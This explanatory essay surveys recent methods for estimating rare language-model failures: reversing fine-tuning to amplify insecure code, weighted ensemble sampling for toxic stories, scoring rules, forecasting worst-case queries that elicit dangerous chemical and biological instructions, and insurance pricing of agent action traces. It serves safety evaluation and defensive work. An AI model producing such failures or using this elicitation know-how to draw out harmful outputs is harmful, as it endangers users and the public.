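The probability of a rare event can be estimated by breaking it into a chain of steps that are each common enough to measure, then multiplying their probabilities. Six steps with a probability of one in ten each, for example, give one in a million. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses this method to estimate how often language models consume extreme amounts of computing resources, which happens too rarely for methods like OpenAI's deployment simulation to measure. Across ten open-weight models and two frontier models, the probability varied substantially with the model and the set of prompts. An estimate from one set of prompts may therefore be inaccurate for customers who make different requests.

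*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that these methods also produce many failures on purpose, which may be dangerous if the failures are severe. Testers need to keep the agent away from real accounts and data.

### Amplifying a failure

Developers often *fine-tune* a model, training it further on selected examples, to stop an unwanted behaviour. If this works, the behaviour may become too rare to count. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, estimate its rate by reversing the fine-tuning until the behaviour is common and then extrapolating back to the fine-tuned model.

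The main example uses Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model fine-tuned to write code that safely compares two secret codes. The model fails if it writes an ordinary equality test, because the time such a test takes can leak information about the secret. Two thousand attempts typically produce no failures, and measuring the failure rates before and after fine-tuning by direct sampling takes a few hundred thousand attempts.

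1. For each possible next word, the program compares the probabilities under the original and the fine-tuned model, and exaggerates the difference in the direction of the original:

   log p_k = log p_original + k × (log p_original − log p_tuned) + constant

Setting k = −1 gives the fine-tuned model and k = 0 the original. Positive values go beyond the original, where failures become frequent. The program looks for a value of k that produces many failures, but not so many that the failure rate has started to level off. It does this by measuring how far the amplified model's word probabilities have moved from the original's, so nobody has to judge any output yet. In the example, it chose k = 4.5. The researchers generated 1,024 responses at that value, and 124 of them, or 12 per cent, were failures. For each failed response, the program also calculates how fast the probability of that exact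 text grows with k. The average of these growth rates is the slope of the logarithm of the failure rate. A straight line with that slope, followed back to k = −1, gives the failure rate of the fine-tuned model.

The extrapolation is long, running from k = 4.5 down to k = −1. If failures became 4.5 times rarer each time k fell by 1, the 12 per cent at k = 4.5 would shrink to about 3 in 100,000 at k = −1. A 10 per cent error in the slope would change that answer by a factor of 2.3.

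Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 such estimates with direct counts, at failure rates down to a few in 100,000. Thirty-seven were within a factor of three of the direct count. For the longer pieces of code, one estimate was 12 per cent of the direct count, and another was five times too high.

The same amplified failures can give a second estimate through *importance sampling*, which weights each failure by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the amplified one. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use this principle to estimate how often a model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. Importance sampling needs no straight line, but it misses any type of failure that the amplified model never produces. For one coding task, none of the fine-tuned model's failing programs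 appeared in the amplified sample, and the weighted estimate was about 1 per cent of the true rate, while the straight-line estimate was 1.3 times the true rate.

The line is not guaranteed to be straight. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts*, which describes an earlier version of the method, warns that the relation is empirical and may break in other settings. The tests by Reichherzer and colleagues cover one model, fixed prompts and short pieces of code. The method also needs the word probabilities of both models, which an outside auditor of a closed system doesn't have. It works only if fine-tuning changed how often the failure occurs. A failure that the developer never thought to train against may not become more common when the training is reversed.

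### Following the promising responses

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves the model unchanged and devotes more of the sampling to responses that seem to be heading toward failure. Suppose a tester starts 100 responses, each with a weight of 0.01, and pauses them after a few words. Two look worrying and 98 look ordinary. The tester replaces the worrying pair with 50 copies and keeps 50 of the ordinary responses, then divides each group's original weight equally among its 50 responses. Each worrying response now has a weight of 0.02/50 = 0.0004, and each ordinary one has a weight of 0.98/50 = 0.0196. The model continues all 100, and the tester repeats the process at later pauses.

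The final estimate is the total weight of the responses that failed. If ten of the worrying copies became harmful after this single round, and no others did, the estimate would be 10 × 0.0004, or 0.4 per cent. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average however the tester sorts the responses, although poor sorting makes it noisier.

The method's efficiency depends on how the partial outputs are sorted. In one test, a small story-writing model produced a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. Sorting partial stories by a toxicity score made the method less efficient than ordinary sampling, because the first few words rarely look toxic. Sorting them first by the model's internal activity and later by the score made it about twice as efficient.

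That gain is modest for such a rare event. Each run used 14,336 samples, in which ordinary sampling would find 0.18 toxic stories on average. Doubling the efficiency raises this to the equivalent of about 0.4. The average estimate over 40 runs was within 5 per cent of the reference value, but the standard deviation of a single run was about one and a half times the estimate.

The method also lets evaluators reuse old samples if they later revise a harm threshold. In another story test, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold, reused the old samples, and came within about 2 per cent of the new rate with their better sorting rules. Two methods that had steered the model towards the original definition gave estimates about 60 per cent too low.

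### Scoring an estimate of almost nothing

Choosing between such methods requires a measure of error, and the usual ones work badly for tiny probabilities. Ordinary squared error barely distinguishes an estimate of zero from a true rate of one in a million. Error on a logarithmic scale is infinite when the estimate is zero, which happens often. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a score that avoids both problems. For a true probability r and an estimate p, the penalty is

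∫ (t − r) / (t + ε)^c dt, from t = r to t = p

which they then rescale so that the same relative error costs about the same at every level of rarity. The small number ε keeps the penalty finite when p is zero. The exponent c sets the balance between the two kinds of error. With c = 1.5 and a negligible ε, an estimate ten times too low costs the same as one ten times too high. With c = 2, the low estimate costs almost five times as much. For any of these settings, a forecaster who wants the best expected score should report an honest estimate.

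Wu and Hilton (2024) introduced the problem of estimating the probabilities of rare outputs in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. A later study tested several methods on small language models, for outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The true values came from running the models on about four billion random inputs. A form of multilevel splitting did best or tied for best when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally. When underestimates were penalized more, it did worse than one of Wu and Hilton's methods, which tends to overestimate.

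For building a prior, an unbiased estimate with a known error seems more useful than the method that errs on the high side, although an operator worried about severe failures might prefer that method. The operator can add caution afterwards by reporting an upper limit, but a bias of unknown size is hard to remove.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

The amplification and weighted-ensemble experiments estimate how often a model fails on a given prompt. A deployed system receives millions of different prompts, and a few of them may account for most of the risk. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a much smaller test to forecast how bad the worst prompts will be.

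One method of forecasting failures from a pre-release test starts with each test query's *elicitation probability*, p, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This can be far above zero even if the query has never produced the behaviour. The method converts p to a score, −log(−log p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. Fitting a line to the ten highest scores and extending it to a share of 1/n predicts the score of the worst query among n.

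−log p for the worst query shrinks by a constant percentage with each tenfold increase in the number of queries. If the worst of 100 queries succeeds once in 1,000 tries, a test of those 100 queries will probably look reassuring. But if −log p shrinks by 40 per cent with each tenfold increase, the worst of 100,000 queries will succeed about 22 per cent of the time.

Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models from 2024, with queries seeking instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all test sizes, 72 per cent of the forecasts for the worst query were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so a minority must have been very far off. An operator would care more about the chance of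 at least one harmful output across all queries. Forecasts of that chance from 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts of a similar kind, but for a less demanding task. It used 30 per cent of a set of 7,725 queries to predict the risk in the other 70 per cent, so the simulated deployment was only about twice as large as the test. The largest deployments Jones and colleagues simulated were about a thousand times the size of their test. They did not study what happens when customers or attackers start asking different questions.

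### What a forecast is worth as a prior

A forecast can serve as a Gamma prior if the typical error of the forecasting method is known. That error determines α, because the spread of a Gamma distribution on a logarithmic scale depends only on α. Suppose about two-thirds of a method's forecasts are within a factor of three of the truth. The standard deviation of the logarithm is then ln 3 and its variance is 1.21, which corresponds to an α of about 1.25. The forecast therefore carries little more weight than one observed incident, even if it is based on many thousands of test responses.

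| Forecast | Factor that covers about two-thirds of errors | α |
|---|---|---|
| Reichherzer and colleagues, short code expressions | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| Reichherzer and colleagues, longer functions | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| A forecast with a typical error of three | 3 | 1.25 |
| Jones and colleagues, from 900 to 90,000 queries | 4.8 | 0.8 |

The last row assumes that the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which is optimistic given how large the worst errors are.

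The forecast then sets β. If the forecast is 0.1 severe failures per million sessions, and proportional errors in either direction are equally likely, the matching prior is Gamma(1.25, 8). Its mean is 0.16, which is above the forecast because the errors are symmetric in proportion, not in absolute size. After 10 million sessions without a severe failure, the posterior is Gamma(1.25, 18), with an upper limit of 0.19 per million. The upper limit with the flat prior is 0.30, so the forecast helps moderately.

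The prior can give too little probability to high failure rates. If errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 95 per cent upper limit before any sessions is 0.61 per million, while Gamma(1.25, 8) gives 0.43. Matching the mean and variance of the rate instead of the spread of its logarithm would lower α from 1.25 to 0.43, so the prior would count as less than half an incident.

A very low forecast again makes a strong prior, despite the small α. A forecast of 0.001 per million with the same relative error gives Gamma(1.25, 800). Under that prior, the chance of two failures in 18 million sessions is about 1 in 1,500. An operator who saw two failures should discard the forecast rather than average it with the data.

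The errors in the table also don't account for most of the differences between testing and deployment. Reichherzer and colleagues compared their estimates with direct counts on the same prompts. An operator must also estimate how often customers send such prompts and how often the resulting failure does severe harm. If these two estimates together add another independent error of a factor of three, the combined error is a factor of 4.7 and α falls to about 0.8.

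### Pricing an agent by its actions

An insurer could judge each piece of work from its *trace*, the log of the agent's actions, instead of forecasting a rate for the whole agent. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) propose this in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* for agents with a defined role and limited permissions. They argue that an insurer should not charge one price per product, because the same model can be harmless in a test environment and ruinous in a financial one.

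Fixed rules classify every action, for example as reading, writing, deleting or moving money. Each action then gets a risk score:

score = irreversibility × (weighted sum of scope, uncertainty, timing and attribution)

Scope is how much the action could affect, and attribution is how clearly the log would show that the agent caused the loss. Because irreversibility multiplies everything else, reading a file scores zero. The trace's overall risk, R, is 60 per cent of the average score plus 40 per cent of the average among the worst fifth of actions, so one dangerous step can dominate a long and harmless log. A formula converts R into a probability of failure:

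probability = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − 6R))

The expected claim is this probability times the likely loss, after applying the deductible, the policy limit and a discount for doubtful attribution.

In the worked example, an agent repairs some date-handling code and then changes a company's live database. Eight of its ten actions score zero. The database change scores 0.62 and raises the probability of failure from 6 to 23 per cent, enough to trigger a review before the change takes effect. With $29,200 at stake, the full trace gives an expected loss of $6,453 and a premium of $12,324.

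In a simulated portfolio, pricing by trace cut the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569 per episode. In a test on 1,000 real coding traces, reviewing the 18.8 per cent of cases where a review was worthwhile under the rules reduced the average of the worst 5 per cent of losses by 72 per cent. Although the traces were real, the losses were calculated rather than observed.

| Input | Source |
|---|---|
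| Actions in the coding test | Real logs from SWE-smith, a public collection of coding tasks |
| Actions in the main portfolio | Simulated, in 25,000 episodes |
| Failure probabilities in the main portfolio | Simulated, with ranges based on published benchmarks |
| Sizes of losses | Assumed for each type of task, with 31 public cases as a check on scale |
| Customers' assets and review costs | Assumed for four types of customer |
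| Insurance claims caused by agents | None |

The simulated result is partly circular. The program draws a failure probability for each episode and then generates actions whose risk scores follow it closely, so a price based on those scores is bound to do well. On 5,000 real coding traces, the risk score only weakly predicted which tasks failed. It ranked a failed task above a successful one 64 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Experts accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, which supports the rules but not the dollar amounts. Xu and colleagues say that the results are not final actuarial rates.

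The level of the probabilities needs checking most. The default formula gives a trace in which the agent only reads files (R = 0) a failure probability of 4.7 per cent per episode, which is more than 400,000 times the invented agent's observed rate of severe failure per session.

A Poisson-Gamma update could correct the overall level of the prices once claims data exist. The insurer would use the number of failures predicted from the traces as the exposure and estimate a single multiplier for all the prices. Suppose the multiplier's prior is Gamma(1, 1), which has a mean of 1, and 1,000 read-only episodes produce no failures where the formula predicts 47. The posterior is then Gamma(1, 48), with a mean of 0.02 and an upper limit of 0.06. Even a short record without failures would therefore show that these prices were at least sixteen times too high. The insurer would need to see actual failures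 to learn whether the scores rank the remaining risks correctly. Xu and colleagues also recommend that the insurer reassess the risk after a major model upgrade.
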